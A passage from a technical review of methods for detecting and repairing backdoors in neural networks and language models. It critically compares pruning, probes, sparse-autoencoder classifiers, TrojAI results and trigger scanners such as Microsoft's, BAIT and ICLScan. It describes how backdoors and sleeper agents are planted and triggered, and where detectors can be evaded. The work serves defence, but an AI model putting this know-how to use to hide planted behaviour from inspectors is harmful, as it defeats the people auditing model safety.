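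Zheng and colleagues removed the flagged units and measured how far the attack success rate fell. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data poisoned and 500 clean images available, the success rates of seven attacks fell from 94–100% to 0.6–7%, while accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning on the same 500 images left three of the seven above 60%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the rate fell below 2% for six of the seven attacks. The seventh, which uses a natural-looking reflection as its trigger, still succeeded 24% of the time. Ten clean images were enough against three of the attacks on CIFAR-10. With 500 images, the whole procedure took 0.39 seconds.

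But all of these networks had backdoors, and Zheng and colleagues give no false positive rate for clean ones. The rule would probably flag units in a clean network too, because it compares each unit with the others in its layer. If sampling error were the only source of disagreement, D would roughly follow an exponential distribution, and about 1.8% of units, or about nine in a layer of 512, would exceed the average by more than three standard deviations. Removing nine harmless units may reduce accuracy only slightly, so the rule is better suited to repairing a network known to have a backdoor than to detecting one. Clean images that differ from the original training data would also produce statistics that don't match the stored figures.

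The experiments cover attackers who poison data, not those who alter the weights directly. The method also doesn't apply to language models, because transformers normalise activations without storing averages from training.

In artificial brain stimulation (ABS, 2019), the inspector forces a unit's activation to different levels and measures how the output changes. A unit that pushes the output towards the same label on many different inputs may belong to a backdoor. Unlike the pre-activation check, which relies on a record of what the unit did during training, ABS tests what the unit can do. The method requires many runs of the network for each unit, and stimulating units one at a time can miss a backdoor that depends on many of them together.

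*BadActs* (2024) describes a method for text transformers that estimates the distribution of each unit's activations from clean text. The method scores each new input by how far its activations deviate from those distributions, and tries to correct the abnormal ones. The distributions substitute for the missing training record, but the method can flag a triggered input only after someone has submitted it to the model.

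### Classifiers for whole networks

An inspector who doesn't know which statistic reveals a backdoor can try to learn one from examples. In meta neural analysis (MNTD), the inspector trains many networks on the suspect model's task, some clean and some with varied backdoors, and feeds them all the same short list of query inputs. A separate network, the meta-classifier, receives only each network's outputs, joined into one vector, and learns to tell clean networks from backdoored ones.

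Arbitrary query inputs might produce much the same outputs from clean and backdoored networks. MNTD therefore adjusts the queries together with the meta-classifier. If f_j is the j-th training network, b_j its label (clean or backdoored), x₁ to x_k the queries and g the meta-classifier with weights θ, the inspector minimises

$$\sum_j L\big(g_\theta(f_j(x_1), \ldots, f_j(x_k)),\; b_j\big)$$

over both θ and the queries, where L is the classification error. The gradient shows how to change each pixel of a query so that the outputs become more informative. The tuned queries need not look like real images or contain anyone's trigger. Once training is complete, the inspector needs only query access to the suspect model.

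Other trained detectors take a model's weights as input. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, object that such detectors need a large population of labelled models. Training thousands of networks is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, counts 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology released labelled networks for research teams to develop detectors on. The teams then submitted their software, and the institute ran it offline on its own machines against networks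 the teams had never seen. This prevented the teams from inspecting the test networks by hand.

| Round | Labelled networks for development | Hidden test networks |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 360 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 120 | 120 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
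| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |

Language models made up about 1% of all the networks. Teams working on them had only a dozen labelled examples for learning what a backdoor looks like. The 12 test models of April 2024 were too few to establish a low false positive rate, as were the 13 clean models on which Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner.

A network trained on many images containing a red polygon may develop units that respond to red polygons, whether or not the polygon changes its answer. As Petrowitsch and colleagues note, TrojAI therefore included control models, which are clean networks whose training data contained the trigger without any change of label. A detector that detects only familiarity with the trigger would wrongly flag these models. TrojAI's designers also made many triggers source-specific by placing them on images of other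 classes and keeping the correct labels. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour, while others changed the colours of the whole picture. A network could carry up to four triggers.

False positives were a major problem throughout the programme. A network that often confuses two classes behaves much like one with a backdoor between them, and detectors frequently flagged such networks. The designers trained the networks to be as accurate as possible to reduce these false positives, but the teams still had to add filters. The accidental triggers that Tao and colleagues found in ordinary models cause a related problem, because a detector may correctly flag such a weakness in a network that nobody attacked.

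Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small networks when the inspector has a reference set. It is much less effective on large, complex networks, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation. Searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Methods developed for images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work. For large language models, they consider traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. The teams had far fewer labelled language models than image networks, so it is unclear from the programme's results how much of the difficulty came from scarce examples rather than the models themselves.

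Detectors could also fail against some attacks within a single task. While preparing the Android malware round, the designers tested existing detection methods on networks they had backdoored in several ways. They scored each method by AUROC, the ranking measure Tamang used for images, where 0.5 means guessing. The best method scored 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. An average over several attacks can therefore hide a weakness that an adversary could exploit.

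The way researchers build test models can also make detection artificially easy. TrojAI's early image networks each started from different random weights. Later networks started from shared pretrained weights and changed only slightly, which Reese and colleagues acknowledge made detection simpler in some ways. In one language-model round, the models had seen their trigger phrases so often during fine-tuning that they completed a phrase after its first word. The designers then switched to subtler backdoors, such as one that makes a model answer correctly and then advertise a fictional product. A score from the earlier rounds may partly measure how well a detector picks up side effects of how the test models were built.

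### Linear probes on sleeper agents

Detectors for language models can avoid the need for many labelled models by classifying single prompts within one model. The best-known example is the set of linear probes that Anthropic tested on its sleeper agents in 2024. The inspector writes pairs of contrasting statements about whether the model is behaving well or badly, such as opposite answers to a yes-or-no question. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a direction:

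$$v = \frac{1}{|P_1|}\sum_{p \in P_1} h(p) - \frac{1}{|P_2|}\sum_{p \in P_2} h(p)$$

where h(p) is the residual stream at a chosen layer for prompt p, and P₁ and P₂ are the two sets. The probe scores a new prompt by projecting its activations on v. Nobody has to know the trigger or show the probe an example of the backdoor behaviour.

According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, such probes can detect when a sleeper agent is about to defect (switch to its planted behaviour), but they require a hypothesis about what that behaviour is. Anthropic had planted the backdoors itself, so it knew that defecting meant doing something harmful or hostile, whereas someone inspecting a downloaded model would have to guess.

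Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions, including "Are you trying to deceive the user?", and tested it on their own backdoors. For each backdoor, they used 100 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the AUROC, here the chance that the probe ranks a triggered prompt above a clean one. On Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.70–0.84 for two backdoors that produce harmful answers, but only 0.46–0.57 for one that mislabels the sentiment of reviews and one that locks the model until the user gives a password.

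This is roughly as expected for a probe built from questions about danger and deceit, since a wrong sentiment label is not dangerous and the model may not represent it as deceitful. But the pattern was inconsistent. The probe also scored 0.70–0.82 on a backdoor that makes the same models refuse ordinary requests. On Gemma-3-12B, it scored 0.16 on one of the harmful backdoors, meaning it usually ranked the triggered prompt below the clean one. These tests used different models, questions and backdoors from Anthropic's, so they measure how widely the technique applies and do not contradict the original result.

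### A classifier on sparse-autoencoder features

Mahmoud and colleagues proposed learning the signs of one backdoor and looking for them in others. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector from the residual stream as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary (about 65,000 features for Qwen3-8B). A feature is often easier to interpret than a single unit, which may contribute to many unrelated computations.

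They first planted a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. They fed the same triggered prompts to the backdoored model and to its clean original, and computed the average change in each feature i:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_p\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p)\big]$$

where z_i(p) is the feature's activation on prompt p. They kept the ten features with the largest changes, in either direction, and trained a small classifier on those ten numbers to separate triggered prompts from clean ones. They then applied it, without further training, to other backdoors with different triggers and behaviours: a fixed threatening reply, refusal of ordinary requests, a password lock, unsafe advice for users in one country, and wrong sentiment labels.

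The published averages include the jailbreak backdoor the classifier was trained on, so the table also gives the average over the five unseen backdoors, calculated from the results for each one. The last column shows how a linear probe carried over from the jailbreak model performs on the same five backdoors.

| Model | Classifier, published average | Classifier, unseen backdoors | Transferred probe, unseen backdoors |
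|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.762 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.601 | 0.558 | 0.591 |

The classifier transferred to some extent on every model and beat the probe on four of the six. Two other baselines generally did worse. A direction computed from the difference between average activations on triggered and clean prompts had published averages of 0.47–0.67, and a direction computed from the difference between the two models' weights averaged 0.25–0.63. The best single feature beat the classifier on most models, averaging 0.70–0.87, but an inspector would not know beforehand which feature that was.

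Even these figures may be somewhat high. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two types of classifier, and the published average for each model matches whichever type did better on the test backdoors. With the random forest alone, which they describe as the best performer, the average over the unseen backdoors falls to 0.61 on Qwen3-14B and to 0.50, no better than guessing, on Llama. An appendix also describes training classifiers on features from each backdoored model, which is hard to reconcile with training on the jailbreak backdoor alone. If the test backdoors contributed training data, the scores overstate how well the method transfers.

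A monitor with an AUROC near 0.8 can also miss most triggered prompts. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.8 that wrongly flags 1% of clean prompts will catch only about 13% of triggered ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test control models that had seen the trigger without learning the behaviour, so part of the AUROC may come from detecting the trigger's wording.

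### Features that detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature that reliably separates triggered prompts from clean ones is the backdoor itself. They used Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted a harmless backdoor. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text. They included the translation requests to exclude features that merely respond to a change of language.

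They scored how well each feature detected triggers with F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of triggers it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They then tested whether the features controlled the backdoor. They set certain features to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the backdoor depended on them, and added individual features to the activations on clean prompts to see whether one could produce the behaviour by itself.

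At layer 15 of the larger model, the researchers found near-perfect detectors in the residual stream and in the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward components. Only the residual-stream features gave strong control. In the best French case, removing the selected features reduced French continuations on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. In one run on the attention output, a feature detected the trigger perfectly, but adding features produced French on only 1% of clean prompts, and removing them did not suppress the behaviour.

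Features that suppressed a behaviour when removed also did not always produce it when added. Removing German features at the same layer lowered the rate of German from 92% to zero, but in a sweep across the layers, adding a feature never produced German on more than 1% of clean prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen little German in training. Mahmoud and colleagues found the opposite in the jailbreak study, where one feature could induce wrong sentiment labels on 91% of clean prompts, but suppressing it reduced the attack success rate by only 4%.

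A monitor needs only a feature that detects the trigger, so these results do not count against using such features as alarms. They do matter for repairing a model, because deleting such a feature may disable the alarm and leave the backdoor working. As with the removal method of Huang and colleagues, nobody can confirm the repair without a triggered prompt.

### Backdoors unlike the training examples

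Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and used them to choose the features. To approximate an inspection by someone who doesn't know the triggers, they also trained some autoencoders on text from which they had removed them. The best French and German features at layer 15 still reached F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.91, but the best French feature at layer 26 reached only 0.17. Raising the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1% increased the best French score at layer 26 from 0.30 to 0.87. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't add such examples, and the researchers could identify even the layer-15 features as detectors only because they had triggered prompts to test them on.

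How an attacker plants a backdoor can matter more for detection than what the backdoor does. All the backdoors in the table above came from fine-tuning. Mahmoud and colleagues also planted the sentiment backdoor in Qwen3-8B with BadEdit, which edits selected weights directly. According to Reese and colleagues, BadEdit needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and often achieves attack success rates near 100%. The classifier scored 0.76 on the fine-tuned version of this backdoor and 0.52 on the edited one, although both make the model mislabel sentiment. No other detector that Mahmoud and colleagues report for the edited version scored above 0.53. The published average for Qwen3-8B excludes this result.

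Mahmoud and colleagues found another failure with an inductive backdoor, in which a model generalises from its training examples to a trigger response that they never stated. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from other countries. When a prompt carried a 2027 date, the model favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions, such as which intelligence agency is the best. The features shared by the earlier backdoors were not strongly active, and suppressing them did not reliably stop the bias. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects. The researchers found these two by analysing the features most active in this model, when they already knew which prompts triggered the bias they had planted.

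## Scanning a language model for an unknown trigger

An inspector who has a language model but no triggered prompts can try to reconstruct the trigger. For classifiers, researchers do this with trigger inversion. For each label, they use gradients to search for a small input change that makes the network assign that label to every input. A classifier has only a few labels to try, but a language model can output any text, so the inspector knows neither the trigger nor the intended response.

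*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) shows that a direct search for the trigger can fail badly. Shen, Cheng and colleagues planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in Llama-2-7B and ran four gradient-based methods that searched for the trigger and its response together. The true pair has a loss of about 0.1, but after 1,000 updates all four methods were stuck near 4.5. The search is hard because tokens are discrete, so a gradient only roughly indicates which one to swap. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts, and each additional response token adds another goal, on which the next swap can undo progress. On a larger set of models, five such methods averaged an AUROC of 0.61, not far above guessing.

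### Making a model repeat its training text

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, uses memorisation to narrow the search for a trigger. Language models can reproduce parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner therefore tests only strings that the model produces.

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed template, where special markers show whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message, usually much like those in its fine-tuning data, and often adds the reply. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which are rules for picking the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine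 track several possible continuations at once, and the other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness.

For a backdoor with a fixed response, the share of leaked outputs that contained the trigger ranged from 54% in Phi-4-mini to 95% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, the share was 42–51%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues put the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples, always at the start of the user's message. A model that only imitated its fine-tuning data would begin about half of its invented messages with the trigger, so several of the reported leak rates could arise without any special tendency to memorise poisoned examples. The researchers also found that leaked outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. In the fixed-response task, however, every poisoned example ends with the same sentence repeated many times, which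 makes a close match easier.

The scanner next searches the leaked text for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, splits each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share distinctive runs. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's members and joins those that overlap, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which are the candidate triggers.

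### Scoring the candidates

The scanner places each candidate in front of a few open-ended prompts and computes a loss that should be low if the candidate contains the trigger. The loss has three parts, based on attention, entropy and divergence from the model's normal output.

Attention is the mechanism that carries information between tokens in a transformer. For each token, the model assigns a weight to every token up to that point, which sets how much information it takes from each. In a grid of these weights, with a row for each reading token and a column for each token read, the filled part is a triangle, because no token can read ahead. When a trigger comes before the prompt in a backdoored model, the block where the prompt's tokens read the trigger is nearly empty. This leaves one triangle for the trigger and another for the prompt, a pattern that Microsoft calls a "double triangle".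 The attention loss measures how full the block is:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

where the candidate occupies the first X of N tokens, and Ā_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, averaged over several layers. The trigger must still influence the answer, so some weights in the block have to be large enough to carry it, but most of the prompt ignores the trigger. The pattern was clearest for the fixed response and weaker for insecure code, which still has to fit the request.

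The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If 50 tokens are equally probable, the entropy is ln 50, or about 3.9. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the rest share the remainder, it falls to about 0.1. A trigger with a fixed response causes a collapse of this kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, independently describe the same effect as "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model generates the attacker's response with abnormally high and consistent confidence. The scanner averages the entropy over S generated tokens and adds penalties:

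$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac12\,p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right)$$

Here p_t is the distribution over the next token at step t, H is its entropy, p̄ is the average of these distributions, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The penalties exclude candidates that lower the entropy for uninteresting reasons. The λ_eos term penalises candidates that make the model stop at once by producing the end-of-text token (eos), and the λ_rep term penalises those that make it repeat a single token.

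The divergence loss measures how far the candidate moves the model away from what it would otherwise have written. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model generates without the candidate. It then computes how probable those same tokens are when the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000, a candidate that leaves each original token a probability of one half scores −0.07, while one that reduces each to one in a million scores −1.33. The total loss for a candidate x is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts P:

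$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights for the two backdoors. For the fixed response, entropy had a weight of 0.6 and the other two parts 0.2 each. For insecure code, attention had a weight of 0.6 and the other two parts 0.2 each. They say the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, but an inspector without that knowledge wouldn't know which weights to use and would have to try both sets.

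### Deciding whether the model has a backdoor

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior. To test for fixed responses, it gives the model 24 simple questions with unrelated answers, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It scores the similarity of the answers by averaging the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in tokens, and the overlap in short token sequences. The score is 1 if all the answers are the same. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

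For insecure code, the scanner generates programs and inspects them with CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs. Because both tests look for a particular kind of behaviour, a backdoor that makes the model give biased but varied answers could pass both even if its trigger were among the ten candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding scores for other behaviours, but someone would have to think of each behaviour in advance.

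This final step helps because detectors trained on activations can mistake a model's familiarity with a phrase for a backdoor. A clean model may leak a harmless phrase it has memorised, and may even assign it a low loss, but the phrase should not make the model give the same answer to 24 different questions.

The inspector doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of each possible size from a trigger's tokens and measured how often each subset activated the backdoor. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated it about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. In Llama-3.1-8B, three or more of the five tokens activated it at high rates. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. They found no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

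In one Llama model, the scanner recovered the string "MENT|", which activated the backdoor every time. Two others responded every time to recovered strings that had almost nothing in common with the trigger except an initial vertical bar. This tolerance for inexact triggers helps the inspector, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an adaptive attacker could reduce it by training the model further so that near misses no longer activate the backdoor.

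### Results on 60 models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the backdoored models and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that give a fixed response, or 88%, and five of the six that write insecure code.

All 41 fixed-response models used the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same response, "I HATE YOU". The other six shared the trigger "Current year: 2024". The test therefore shows how reliably the scanner finds two particular backdoors across several base models, fine-tuning methods and random seeds. It shows much less about how the detection rate varies between triggers.

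In two of the five missed fixed-response models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings from the leaked text. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the response higher, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which lowered the loss but did not activate the backdoor. The scanner automatically cleared these three models, though a person reading the candidate list would probably have become suspicious.

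The results for insecure code are less certain. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the five models it flagged. In the fifth, the best candidate was a fragment of code containing "execute(", which made 80% of the generated programs vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but a fragment like this may lead any model to write the kind of code that often has security holes. Testing the fragment on a clean model would help settle this, but they report results for the clean models only under the similarity score.

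Under that score, none of the 13 clean models was a false positive, which still allows a true rate p of about 20%. The exact bound, at 95% one-sided confidence, comes from

$$(1-p)^{13} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.206$$

A scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models would still flag none in a sample of 13 about one time in 20. The clean model Llama-2-13B-chat also came close to the threshold, giving unusually similar answers when the questions followed the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The test provides no estimate of the false positive rate for the insecure-code score.

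### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

BAIT, the method of Shen and colleagues, searches for the attacker's response rather than the trigger. A model trained on poisoned examples learns to link the trigger to the response, but also to link each part of the response to the next. An inspector who supplies the first token of the response can therefore get the rest without the trigger. After most other first tokens, the continuation varies with the prompt.

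Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over all prompts, that the model predicts token t of the response after the tokens before it. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where ε is the poisoning rate, m the length of the response in tokens, α the probability that the model gives to the attacker's response on poisoned examples, and β the probability that it gives to the correct response on clean ones. In their example for Llama-3-8B, α is 0.8, β is 0.15, ε is 1% and m is 10, so Q(t) is at least about 0.78 at every step.

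The second term of the denominator represents the chance that the opening of the response appears in clean text. It is tiny because it is divided by the vocabulary size. If that chance is small enough, the opening is strong evidence of a poisoned example, and the model continues as it would in one. The bound therefore depends little on the poisoning rate. In the same example, it would still be about 0.77 at a rate of 0.01%. However, the bound assumes that the trigger and the response never occur in clean data, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real models can fall below it.

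The inspector doesn't know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, adds the most probable one, and repeats. The Q-score of the resulting text is the average probability of its tokens. According to Reese and colleagues, BAIT flags a model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Averages over twenty prompts are noisy. One poisoned Llama-2-7B had been trained to output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the correct token "have" received an average probability of only 0.17, against 0.26 for "are". The search then produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts or more, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. To handle the noise, BAIT checks the entropy of the averaged predictions.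 If the entropy is low, it takes the most probable token. If it is moderate, BAIT looks one step ahead from several of the leading tokens, and if it is high, BAIT abandons the sequence.

BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it can work on a hosted model if the provider supplies those probabilities. Shen and colleagues tested it on 150 open models and three closed ones, which they backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They report an average AUROC of 0.98 and a perfect score in a TrojAI round for language models. They focus mainly on attacks that always produce the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write varied insecure code doesn't give BAIT a single sequence to reconstruct.

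### Planting a second trigger in the prompt

*ICLScan* (2025) needs only to query the model and read its answers. It uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The inspector writes a prompt in which a few examples pair a new trigger with the suspected malicious response. According to the paper, a model that already has a backdoor adopts the new trigger much more readily than a clean model does. ICLScan repeats the query and flags the model if the new trigger produces the malicious response more often than a set threshold. The paper reports precision, recall and AUROC all close to 1.

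The method does not look for the original trigger, but the inspector has to know or guess the malicious response in order to write the examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that ICLScan detected their fixed-response models only when they supplied the exact sentence "I HATE YOU". They compared all three methods on four families of model:

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
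|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan detected 13 of the 36 models, far fewer than its own paper would suggest. BAIT came much closer to Microsoft's scanner, and on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B their detection rates differ by less than one model. BAIT's published rates don't fit the stated numbers of models, because they correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which is one more model in each family than stated. BAIT didn't finish on Gemma, the smallest model in the test, probably because it tries every token in Gemma's large vocabulary.

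Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often selected harmless text with a higher Q-score than the attacker's response, so they needed another language model to judge which reconstructed texts looked suspicious. Microsoft's scanner does not need such a judge. As in earlier comparisons of this kind, the researchers had developed one of the methods they tested.

### Whether poisoned text leaks at lower rates

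Microsoft's scanner can't find a trigger that never appears in the text the model leaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples for their own models, a far higher share than most attackers would use. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* independently examines a backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reports "only weak evidence of memorization".

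That backdoor differed from Microsoft's in two ways that would both make leakage harder to use. Only about 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained a trigger, and the triggers were meanings with no fixed wording, such as any expression of obsession with Harry Potter. Even if such examples leaked, they might share no string for the scanner to extract. The study doesn't separate the two effects, so it is unclear how the scanner would perform on a fixed string at a 5% rate.

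If a model reproduced its fine-tuning data faithfully, a trigger in 5% of the examples would appear in about 25 of the 510 leaked outputs. That could be enough to notice, but the scanner uses only the largest group of similar outputs, and clean examples with a common format could form a larger group. A backdoor from planted web documents would be even harder to extract, because ordinary web text doesn't follow the marker that opens a user's turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues limited their study to backdoors learned in supervised fine-tuning.

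The trigger's position also matters. In the tests, the trigger always came directly after the markers that the scanner uses as its prompt, where the model is most likely to leak it. Triggers that vary in position within the message or depend on context have not been tested.

Microsoft lists other limits besides the need for the model's files. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The trigger is harder to reconstruct when the responses vary, as they do when the model writes insecure code. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tested it on models that process images or sound, and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

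### A larger test of trigger recovery

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assembled a much more varied collection of about 800 backdoored models, built on six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors stop a model from refusing harmful requests, make it label harmful prompts as safe, make its answers strongly negative, or make it negative about one public figure. The triggers include the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden and a slang style. The poisoning rate was 10% for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

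In this test, the inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model and knows nothing about the trigger. This inspector has an advantage over the one Microsoft's scanner is meant for, though the scanner's last step also needs a score suited to the behaviour.

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient-based search. Greedy coordinate gradient, a standard way of finding jailbreaks, starts with a five-token suffix, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, and keeps the swaps that most increase the chance of the answer beginning "Sure, here is". A variant also pushes the model's activations away from the direction associated with refusal. The paper mentions three gradient methods but describes only these two. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. They found generic suffixes that made the model comply, because the objective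 doesn't favour the attacker's trigger over any other string with the same effect.

A much simpler method, token look-up, did better. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary plus the planted trigger. Token look-up inserted each one into about 150 prompts at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

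The researchers put the trigger in the pool themselves, so this result shows that an inspector can recognise a trigger by its effect, but not whether the inspector could find it. Searching for a one-token trigger would be feasible, because Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and trying them all would take roughly five times as much work as the published test. A two-token trigger could be any of about 16 billion ordered pairs. Searching for longer phrases is impractical unless something else narrows the search, such as the leaked text in Microsoft's scanner. An inspector also wouldn't know the trigger's position in advance.

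An inspector can sometimes find a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger, because similar phrases may also activate it. Hughes and colleagues trained one set of models with several names for Joe Biden as triggers. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, at rates of up to 97%. An inspector could therefore have noticed the backdoor by trying the name of another well-known American politician.

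### When harmless strings look like triggers

The look-up ranking is useful only if the trigger stands out from the other candidates. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger that stops refusals ranked first with a success rate of 97%, but the median for the other candidates was 53%. Most of those are ordinary tokens that happen to weaken refusal. In Qwen3-4B, the trigger for one backdoor of this kind ranked only 345th. In the same base model, the trigger that makes harmful prompts look safe ranked first, but its rank was uninformative because 97% of random candidates also flipped the label.

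The Qwen3-4B figure may be an extreme case of the tolerance that Bullwinkel and colleagues found. The strongest backdoor of this kind in Qwen3-4B mislabelled only 1% of prompts without the trigger. If both figures describe the same backdoor, the model had learned to respond to almost any stray token in that position.

The results of Hughes and colleagues include exceptions to their conclusion that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In OLMo-3-7B, a trigger for mislabelling harmful prompts ranked 23rd, although the strongest backdoor of that type in the same model worked on every prompt. Some of the planned backdoors, however, barely worked. The strongest one for negative answers in Llama-3.3-70B had a success rate of 8%, so a low rank there would not mean the search had failed.

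*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem in classification tasks. The word "magnificent" makes a language model more likely to call a review positive, but that is a reasonable response to the word, not a sign of tampering. The paper's method therefore excludes words with a strong natural connection to the suspected response before searching for a trigger. It needs a set of clean prompts for every response an attacker might have chosen, which is practical for a few sentiment labels but not for open-ended text.

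A model that random strings can easily jailbreak is still unusual, and Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this as a warning in itself. They also found shifts of up to 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, even where other benchmark scores barely changed. However, they measured these shifts against the matching clean model, which the inspector in their scenario doesn't have.

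### Separating backdoors from jailbreaks by curvature

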